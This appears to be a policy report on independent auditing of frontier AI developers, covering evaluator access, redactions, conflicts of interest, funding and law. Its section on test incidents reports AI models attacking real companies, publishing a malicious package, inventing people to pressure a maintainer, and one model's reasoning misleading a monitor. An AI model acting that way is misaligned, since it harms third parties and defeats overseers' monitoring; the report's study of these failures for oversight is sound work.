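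|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Models, checkpoints and records needed for its four claims | OpenAI chooses the staff it can speak to freely |
| METR | Samples of checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records | The alignment assessment covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Models, safety documents and researchers | OpenAI approves each of these in advance |
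| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Goodfire seems to be acting more as a specialist contractor than an auditor, though it plans to publish what it learns. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be "less expansive" than the alignment assessment METR had proposed.

### What happens to an employee's remark

Apollo can't publish what it learns from a conversation with an employee unless it can confirm the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a weekend. Apollo could check the monitoring records and publish the finding if they show the gap. If Apollo doesn't have those records, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

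This rule protects OpenAI from a careless remark that turns out to be wrong. It is also better than a plain ban because a refusal leaves a public record. But when OpenAI is asked for an attestation, it learns that somebody talked, and if only three people knew about that weekend, it may work out who. An engineer who understands the rule may therefore say nothing. In its proposal of 14 October, METR called for private interviews with staff. These would reduce the problem only if evaluators could also use what they heard without identifying the source.

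Somebody from OpenAI accompanied the METR and Redwood researchers on site. An escort makes it harder for evaluators to copy secrets, but also harder for employees to speak frankly with them.

### Criticism, and the companies' replies

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Critics say the November agreements fall short of that promise. Von Arx of Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. Slack conversations might show, for example, that everyone on a team had stopped reading alerts, when the monitoring record shows only that one alert went unanswered.

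OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models most relevant to the claims being assessed. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and considers the partners credible and the questions valuable, but he thinks the agreements do not meet Altman's promise.

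Judging by the terms, the critics are right about the promise, since an employee doesn't normally need permission to talk to a colleague. Separately, whether the access is enough for the work may depend on the assessor. For example, Apollo can probably examine training incentives without access to Slack. It would have much more trouble supporting the claim that no model has attempted subversion in internal use, because staff may have discussed an incident that nobody formally recorded.

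Control over publication caused a sharper dispute. Anthropic's chief executive had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. One of the two sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

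Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell exactly what either company asked for. But a contract that Reuters saw supports part of the sources' account, because its terms can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

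Evaluators' independence depends on more than their formal rights. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. The cautious editing of the Hugging Face report, described earlier, is one example. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter that sets minimum conditions for evaluators, among them protection from retaliation. Independence also depends on who pays the evaluators and who can replace them.

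Anthropic's more generous terms have drawn a different criticism. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but Krell points out that bank supervision relies on teams of rotating examiners and processes established over decades.

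The volume of material supports his point. A transcript of two million tokens contains about 1.5 million words, which takes 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Six people reading full-time, 40 hours a week, would finish between two and three such transcripts a week. The Hugging Face investigators had about 1,300 transcripts to review. An embedded team therefore has to read only a sample or delegate most of the reading to AI, so employee-like access is not evidence that anyone has looked at most of the material it covers.

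### What internal data added to METR's report on Anthropic

METR's report of 5 November 2026 is a good test of how useful deep access is. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it, so it doesn't show how the October terms work in practice.

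In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of the data it saw, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, historical figures on training efficiency, computing use, headcount, surveys, and internal documents on research by AI systems. METR also held about 15 interviews, which by agreement covered a wide range of topics but excluded particularly sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information altogether.

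METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

A document Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model put the speed-up at 1.7 times. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models had finished training between July and October. The difference between the two figures is small compared with the interval. However, Mowshowitz argues that someone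 who looked only at public models could still have claimed that capability jumped once and then progressed at the old rate. The unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible.

Internal data was more valuable for finding the cause of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, which it could hardly have established without the company's computing figures. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, but stressed how uncertain this was. Access also gave METR a reason to discount informal Slack polls in which staff estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into them and individual productivity isn't the same as the company's productivity.

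METR also read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", which no one could have checked from that version alone.

### What redaction removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

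METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, meaning a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas that could slow further progress. It wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its view changed several times as it received more detailed information. A second opinion would probably be more useful here than anywhere else in the report, but outsiders can't check the analysis because Anthropic redacted it.

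McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason deserves some weight regardless of Anthropic's profits, since faster progress everywhere would worsen the risk that METR was studying. But the same argument would justify hiding almost any evidence about the causes of rapid progress, and outsiders can't judge whether it justifies a particular redaction.

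A second evaluator could read the unredacted report and publish only whether it agreed with each conclusion. Rivals would learn almost nothing from that, and the public would no longer depend on one team. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress ask for the full version, by subpoena if necessary. Anthropic's October terms may also help, because they limit redactions to categories fixed in advance, but how much they help will depend on the categories. Anthropic considers details of computing and training commercially sensitive, and those are the details METR needed to explain the acceleration.

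### Evidence that developers don't own

METR's finding about compute relied on figures that Anthropic supplied. METR's summary of the data lists no bills from a cloud provider or electricity meter readings. There is no sign that the figures were wrong, but an evaluator who distrusted the company would want records from another source.

A developer can't grant access to most of that evidence because other companies hold it. The chip designer has the circuit design, the firmware source code and the signing keys. The foundry, which manufactures the chips, has the layout files and production records. The cloud provider has the inventory and billing records and controls access to the building. In 2025 Anthropic ran Claude on chips designed by NVIDIA, Amazon and Google, so an evaluator who wanted to check everything from the model down to the chips would have needed permission from all three companies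 and their foundries.

None of the Anthropic and OpenAI terms described above gives evaluators rights over a supplier's records or premises. The August pilot came closer, but only because Google was both the model's developer and the cloud provider. The S.A.F.E. firmware reviews give outsiders access to source code, but the vendor chooses the reviewer and the full report is confidential.

NVIDIA also signed the White House accord in September 2026, so the outside auditor it promised could in principle examine its firmware and how it protects its signing keys. But the one-page accord doesn't state how such reviews should work or oblige NVIDIA to help an evaluator working at one of its customers.

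An agreement on computing records would be the easiest to start with. The cloud provider could send the evaluator its monthly count of chip-hours directly, and the evaluator could publish only whether it matched the developer's figures to within, say, 2%. The developer would have to consent, because the records reveal how much computing power it buys, but neither party would need to disclose a design.

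Access to chip designs is harder to arrange. A foundry makes chips for competing companies and can't show an evaluator one customer's layout without that customer's permission. The evaluator would therefore need both the designer and the foundry to agree, and would probably have to view the layout in a secure room at one of them.

When a bank buys technology services, such as cloud computing, to support critical functions, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires the contract to let the bank, an auditor it appoints and the regulator inspect the provider. AI developers could ask for a similar clause for their evaluators when they next renew a cloud contract. Some cloud providers might accept it from the largest developers because they value their business. These developers have less leverage over NVIDIA while its chips are hard to replace.

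## Who has the skills for each layer

Access to a chip's design or a model's weights only helps people who can interpret them. A virologist may be able to judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work without knowing how to check that a chip starts up securely, and a firmware specialist could easily miss a dangerous answer about viruses.

Even tests of a single model need several kinds of specialist. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), METR measured GPT-5's time horizon, SecureBio gave the model a virology test, and the cybersecurity firm Irregular also assessed it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that SecureBio found GPT-5.5 could troubleshoot virology experiments at above expert level. It also reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) needed six hours to find a universal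 jailbreak, a technique for getting past the model's safeguards.

The next table starts at the bottom of the stack. For organizations that work mainly in other fields, it lists the experience they could bring.

| Candidate | Layers | What it has done |
|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria laboratories | Chips and firmware | Test security products, such as smart-card chips, against an international standard |
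| NCC Group | Firmware, serving software | Audited the Caliptra root of trust; reviewed Meta's and Google's private AI clouds |
| UL Solutions and the TÜV companies | Data-centre equipment | Test and certify electrical products; a UL Solutions employee co-wrote the 2026 audit proposal |
| Goodfire | Model | Agreed in November 2026 to analyse OpenAI's models during training |
| Apollo Research | Model | Tested Muse Spark and GPT-5.6 Sol |
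| Transluce | Model | Agreed in November 2026 to look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests |
| SecureBio | Model | Tested virology skills; is reviewing part of Anthropic's risk report |
| US national laboratories | Model, safeguards | Helped Anthropic build a filter for questions about nuclear weapons |
| UK AISI | Model, safeguards | Tested hacking skills and filters; ran auditing games on sandbagging |
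| CAISI | Safeguards, product software | Combined two software flaws with agent hijacking to attack ChatGPT Agent |
| Faculty, owned by Accenture | Model, safeguards | Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, due to test safeguards and alignment |
| METR | Model, safeguards, organisation | Measured time horizons; attacked monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI; assessed internal agents at four companies |
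| EU AI Office | Model, organisation | Enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and can evaluate them or appoint experts to do so |

None of the work in the table covers every layer of one company's stack. METR has the widest experience of the upper layers, but it relied on Anthropic's own figures for computing power. NCC Group has worked on firmware and serving software, but its reviews of AI services covered privacy, not what the models could do. An evaluator may also cover only part of a layer. METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 asked whether the model could speed up AI research, and Tom's Guide points out that METR explicitly left out alignment.

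The scarcest skills are probably those needed for serving software and compute accounting, because most people who have run thousands of accelerators work for developers or cloud providers. OpenAI described a similar shortage when it released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. It said few organisations outside the major laboratories had the equipment and expertise to test how dangerous the models could become if a malicious user retrained them. OpenAI therefore ran the experiment itself and asked outsiders to review its methods and results over several weeks. It adopted some of their recommendations and explained why it rejected others. This is a sensible way to use scarce experts, although the reviewers had to rely on OpenAI's data.

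### A lead auditor and several specialists

Brundage and colleagues suggest that an auditor who lacks some of the expertise needed could subcontract parts of the work or form a consortium. Either way, a lead auditor should answer for the overall conclusion, as one does when accountants audit a group of companies. Otherwise each specialist can truthfully report that its own part was sound while nobody is responsible for the whole.

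For the claim that the public service runs the tested model with its safeguards on, the work might go like this:

1. The lead auditor splits the claim into sub-claims and gives each to a specialist, with an agreed list of versions, machines and dates.
2. Each specialist writes down what it assumes about the other layers. The team testing the filters, for instance, assumes that every request passes through them.
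3. The lead auditor gives someone the job of checking each assumption.
4. The specialists report their evidence and its limits, and the lead auditor looks for contradictions.
5. The lead auditor writes and signs the conclusion.

Six specialist teams form 15 pairs, and mistakes can arise within any pair. The hardware team may check machines in one region while the model team tests a service that runs in another. Two teams may use "the release version" to mean different builds, or each may think the other has checked the network.

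A fix can also arrive too late for anyone to test it. OpenAI says it dealt with the jailbreak that UK AISI found in GPT-5.5, but according to Transformer, the institute couldn't verify how well the final configuration worked. The lead auditor should leave time to test fixes. When one team relies on another's measurement, both teams should take it. For example, the model team can hash the weights it tested, and the serving team can hash the weights on a live server.

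### Tests that reached real organisations

In 2026, Anthropic was testing whether Claude models could break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information, using test environments that Irregular had built. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but they did. Both organisations had wrongly assumed there was no access, and the mistake caused real damage.

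Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models attacking real systems during tests. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its target, so it attacked a real company whose website had the same name. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a third company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

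Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

The two companies describe the cause differently. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and says neither company knew the environments were online. It accepts that both could have checked the connections and read the logs more carefully. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario and says the firm's background check missed the real website. But Anthropic says the first three incidents each involved a different scenario. Both accounts could be partly right if the scenarios shared one network fault, but a buyer would need a fuller explanation to know whether Irregular had fixed everything.

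Irregular had also tested models for OpenAI and Meta that compromised real systems. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the firm refused to say whether other clients were affected. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Alan Woodward accused the firm of using ambiguous language that made several compromises sound like one.

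They also disagree about the models. Irregular doesn't think the incident reveals anything notable about any particular model. Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, but after further experiments it decided the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic's later view has better support, but the company also believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

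UK AISI ran the other test itself, between 25 and 28 July, and deliberately left internet access open. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and the other involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no evidence of real-world harm.

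AISI accepts that its set-up contributed to the misbehaviour. Some of its prompts were misconfigured, so the agent wrongly treated the task as impossible to solve within the intended scope. AISI was also too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, and had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. But some agents misbehaved even with the right instructions. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, against 0–13% for three other models.

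Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said many cybersecurity professionals would see Anthropic's failure to keep its tests offline as "sloppy". He thinks a mainstream cybersecurity company could face lawsuits for similar mistakes (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*).

In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those by third parties. It now asks outside cyber evaluators to take several precautions:

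- Keep the test offline by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins.
- Confirm that the task has a solution.
- Tell the model what it must not do. "You should not access the internet" is still a clear instruction if the connection turns out to be open, while "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
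- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the run if it goes out of scope.

Evaluators also have to protect themselves from ordinary attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March someone stole one of its keys for using public models, and in May attackers probed its systems. It believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case, but it treated both events as near misses. Its initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties.

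### Testing the evaluators

A good reputation is weak evidence that an evaluator can find a particular kind of fault. A buyer can test that ability by planting known faults in copies of the system, as researchers do in auditing games. If an evaluator finds all 14 of 14 planted faults, the buyer can be 95% confident that it finds at least 80% of faults like those, because an evaluator that finds 80% would find all 14 only about 4% of the time (0.8¹⁴). If it finds only 12, the buyer can be 95% confident only that it finds at least about 61%. Some copies should contain no fault, to measure how often the evaluator raises a false alarm.

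Specialists could each pass such a test and still fail as a team. The buyer could also test the lead auditor by planting a fault that crosses layers, such as a routing rule that sends 1% of requests to an undeclared machine with no filters. The serving team might see the rule and think it harmless, while the hardware team might not know the machine exists.

A second team can help estimate how many faults both teams missed. Suppose the first team finds 10 faults, and the second finds 8, including 4 of the first team's 10. This suggests the second team finds about 40% of all faults, so its 8 would be 40% of about 20. Together the teams found 14 different faults, so about 6 remain. This calculation assumes the teams work independently and all the faults are about equally easy to find. If both teams miss the same difficult faults, the real number of missed faults is higher.

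A second team can also challenge an argument that looks sound. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It objected to the weak staff survey and also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

Accreditation could make such tests routine. Testing laboratories in other fields often seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025. An outside body examines their staff, equipment and methods, and the laboratories usually compare their measurements of the same sample with one another's. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting frontier AI auditors in tiers, with endorsements for specialities. Each endorsement could require the evaluator to publish its rates of missed faults and false alarms in that speciality, so a good record in biology wouldn't qualify it to run cyber tests.

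The Irregular incidents came from a mistake in the set-up of particular tests, so an occasional inspection might not have prevented them. Trying to reach an outside website before each run would have been more likely to reveal the mistake.

### How many evaluators there are

CNBC reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Its contributions in 2024 totaled $13.6 million, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because donors may pay their commitments over several years. At an illustrative $500,000 a year per evaluator, including computing power, $71 million would pay for about 140 years of one person's work, but METR would still have to find and train the people.

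Demand for METR's work is already high. Six of its employees are embedded at Anthropic. It has also agreed to investigate the four Claude incidents, initially for eight weeks, and to study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. UK AISI wants METR to review its incident as well. If METR's methods miss a type of problem, that could weaken several of the most important outside checks at once, much as Irregular's mistakes affected several developers.

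Krell of Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit Anthropic. He told Global Security Mag that he has seen two auditors in a large organisation find real problems in the areas they had time to reach, but provide no real assurance about the rest. An embedded team should therefore list the areas it didn't examine.

Vals AI, which tests models on industry-specific tasks, has also grown from eight employees to roughly 30 this year. But Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania told CNBC that the field was "not robust enough right now". Developers also leave evaluators little time. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run at least thousands of simulations before a model's release.

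### AI agents as auditors' assistants

Evaluators have so few people that they increasingly use AI to read records. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, then used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. At five minutes per transcript, human review would have taken about 767,000 hours, or more than 380 years of full-time work for one person.

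The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is only modest evidence that it would catch an unknown one, because a method that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic's first search, which also used AI agents, had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which the company discovered while gathering files for METR.

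The model under investigation can also mislead an AI reviewer. Anthropic found that a monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated. It did catch the other main incidents. Separate monitors, designed to block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

If evaluators use the audited company's own model for the audit, that model may share the faults of the model under investigation or even protect it, a risk that the Hugging Face investigators couldn't rule out. Using a rival's model reduces that risk, but the evaluators might have to send confidential records to the rival's servers, and the audited company could reasonably object.

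An evaluator can avoid sending records to any developer by running an open-weight model on its own machines. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security told Gallagher and colleagues in an interview that Hugging Face used an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai to investigate the attack on its systems after it couldn't rely on an American model. Open-weight models are usually less capable than the best closed ones, and they have developers too, so the evaluator still has to test how well they work as reviewers.

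People rereading a random sample of the transcripts that the AI rejected would catch common mistakes but probably miss rare ones. Evaluators can learn more about rare incidents by planting realistic examples among the transcripts and counting how many the AI finds. In some of these examples, the model's reasoning should give an innocent explanation for a harmful action, because this misled Anthropic's monitor.

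## Who pays, accredits and compels evaluators

A skilled evaluator with good access may still go easy on a company, even without being bribed. When a result is borderline, an evaluator who hopes for more work from the company may choose milder wording or accept an explanation they would otherwise have questioned.

### How conflicts of interest arise

Payment is the most obvious source of bias. An evaluator's fee shouldn't depend on its findings, but Brundage and colleagues point out that even if it doesn't, auditors may believe that future work depends on a favourable report. Suppose a company pays an evaluator $1 million a year, the evaluator hopes to keep the contract for another five years, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing it by 30 percentage points. The harsh report would cost the evaluator $1.5 million in expected income, even though this year's fee is the same regardless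 of the findings.

Other industries limit how much an auditor can depend on one client, typically to 10% or 15% of its annual fees. Such a limit would be difficult to meet in frontier AI. Five model developers signed the White House accord in September 2026, and an auditor paid equally by those five alone would get 20% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or auditors that also have clients outside frontier AI.

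Evaluators often hold shares in AI developers because many of the people qualified to do this work used to be employed by them. Some can't sell quickly because several of the companies are still private. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. They also favour cooling-off periods for people who move between a developer and an auditor. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts, a recent employee of the developer could do a narrow technical task under another person's supervision.

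Evaluators who take no money can still fear losing access. A nonprofit that studies unreleased models, for example, can't do its work if developers stop inviting it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that independence isn't only about payment, and that an auditor also has to ask what will happen after an unfavourable report.

### What went wrong at Enron

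The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions of dollars in consulting fees from it. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Enron collapsed in 2001, and thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions.

The US Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. It barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit, and required the partner in charge to change every five years. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can punish them. Fees from listed companies and brokers pay for the PCAOB. Listed companies still pay their own auditors, but a committee of the company's board of directors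 now has to choose them.

Congress introduced these remedies together, so it is hard to tell how much each one helped. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors have to sign their findings. They say only that disclosing audit terms publicly may improve quality.

The best evidence on changing who pays evaluators comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Esther Duflo and other economists ran an experiment in which some factories were instead randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that someone might repeat the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

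The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that pooled payment would work without the repeat measurements. Repeat measurements suit some layers of an AI system better than others. A second team can easily recalculate a hash or resend harmful requests to a filter, but it may have no correct answer to check a judgement that a model is aligned against.

### The evaluators' own rules

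Evaluators have written two sets of rules for themselves through the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs. Transluce's *Governance* describes AEF-1, published in December 2025, as a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. AEF-1 bars payment that depends on the results and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

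The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, is stricter about embedded evaluators. It says frontier AI companies should not own or govern these organisations or have "other significant commercial business with them". It also asks companies to embed several organisations with different expertise and to let them publish their disagreements. Publishing disagreements is useful because it's easier to spot an evaluator who has become too friendly with a company by comparing them with one who hasn't.

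In a critical blog post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds large gaps in AEF-1. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Donors to an evaluator may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman gives the invented example of an evaluator funded by his father's charity, while his father invests in the company under evaluation. Before the evaluation is finished, the evaluator's sister, who works at the company, offers him a job at four times his salary.

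Most of these gaps would be easy to close. An evaluator could disclose employment from the past three years and any job offer received during the work, and could ask large donors to list their AI holdings. The problem Bak-Coleman raises about future access is harder to fix, because evaluators' rules can't make a developer invite them back. The forum also has an interest in the rules, since they would bind its members. Transluce, which chairs the forum, has since signed an agreement to assess OpenAI.

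### METR and Accenture

METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations or risk assessments, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. METR therefore has no fees to lose, though it still has reason to fear losing access. Tom's Guide reports that METR worked on its summary on Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the text, though METR approved the final version.

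AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics also question METR's independence for other reasons. One of them, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, points to ties between METR and Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. That addresses funding but not friendships or ties to former colleagues, which AI evaluators can hardly avoid while so few people do this work.

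Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, which Accenture owns, and Anthropic is paying for Accenture's contribution directly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the company is doing this because it considers the work important and urgent, but would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.

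Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. This looks like the "other significant commercial business" that the open letter warns against, and it resembles Andersen's position at Enron, although nobody has accused Faculty of distorting a finding. But Accenture doesn't depend on Anthropic for its survival. If Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture in equal parts over five years, it would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Faculty is much smaller, so its managers could depend on the contract far more than their parent company does.

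Accenture would easily meet a limit on income from one client but would probably fail a ban on other business with the clients it evaluates. METR has no fee to lose, but it would struggle to do its work if developers denied it access. Readers of either organisation's reports need to know how far it depends on developers for both business and access.

### Other ways to fund the work

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and estimate that a top company would contribute $10 million to $50 million. By Brundage and colleagues' January 2026 cost estimates, even $10 million would cover several AAL-2 audits or a year of continuous work at AAL-3.

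The fund would need protection from its contributors. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run it, with representatives of industry and civil society, and they would make assessors rotate between companies. They also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial funding. If contributions stayed voluntary, a company could threaten to leave after a bad report, so a compulsory levy would work better.

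| Who pays | Example or precedent | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Anthropic and Accenture | Money is available at once | The company can choose and drop its evaluator |
| Philanthropists | METR | No fee from the company | Donors may have stakes in AI, and can stop giving |
| A pooled levy | The fees that fund the PCAOB | No single company controls the payment | Contributors may try to influence the fund |
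| Insurers | The German boiler inspectors who became TÜV | An insurer loses money if it overlooks a danger | Insurers care mainly about losses they would have to pay for |
| Government | UK AISI and CAISI | It can add legal powers to the money | Budgets and priorities change with politics |

Insurers have long played this role. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865 and killed a worker, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, which became the first TÜV. Koivula and Tlaie think insurers could charge less to AI companies that pass a credible assessment. However, AI failures could hit many customers at once, which makes them harder to insure than separate boiler explosions. An insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million also has little financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion.

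Brundage and colleagues asked for progress by the end of 2026, before the sector grew much larger, on alternatives to companies paying their own auditors. In September, Anthropic still described the funding of independent evaluation as unsettled.

### Who would oversee the auditors

Disclosure helps only if someone acts on it. Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Government would give final approval to its standards, but the body could change them about as fast as the industry changes.

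Fathom, a policy nonprofit, has proposed a different scheme, in which government would license independent verification organisations (IVOs) to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without public oversight, evaluators who rely on the big laboratories for income could "start rubber-stamping stuff".

A PCAOB inspector can reread an accountant's working papers years later. AI audits are harder to inspect afterwards because AI systems change and their answers vary, so Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* calls for continuous, repeated evaluation. To check such work, an oversight body would have to make auditors keep the exact prompts, answers, model hashes and settings. It would also need inspectors who understand these records, and those inspectors would come from the same small pool of experts as the auditors.

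### What the law requires in December 2026

| Measure | Status | Must a developer accept an outside evaluation? | Who evaluates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary code linked to the AI Act | Yes, if it has signed and its model could pose systemic risks, with exceptions | Qualified external evaluators |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable for general-purpose models since August 2026 | Yes, if the Commission decides to evaluate its model | The AI Office, or experts it appoints |
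| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Yes, every year from 2028 | Auditors |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | Licensing and registering evaluators doesn't in itself create this duty | IVOs and registered auditors |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | The law relies mainly on disclosure to the public and the state | State officials review what developers report |
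| White House accord | Voluntary | Only as a promise | An outside auditor or evaluator |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | It would make IVOs part of federal oversight | Licensed IVOs |

The EU has the strongest powers in force. Under the Code of Practice, developers of models that could pose systemic risks have to give external evaluators free access for testing, as Fortune (2026) reported in January. Signatories can skip external evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception could become important while evaluators are so scarce. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the EU's AI Office held on what should count as qualified and independent.

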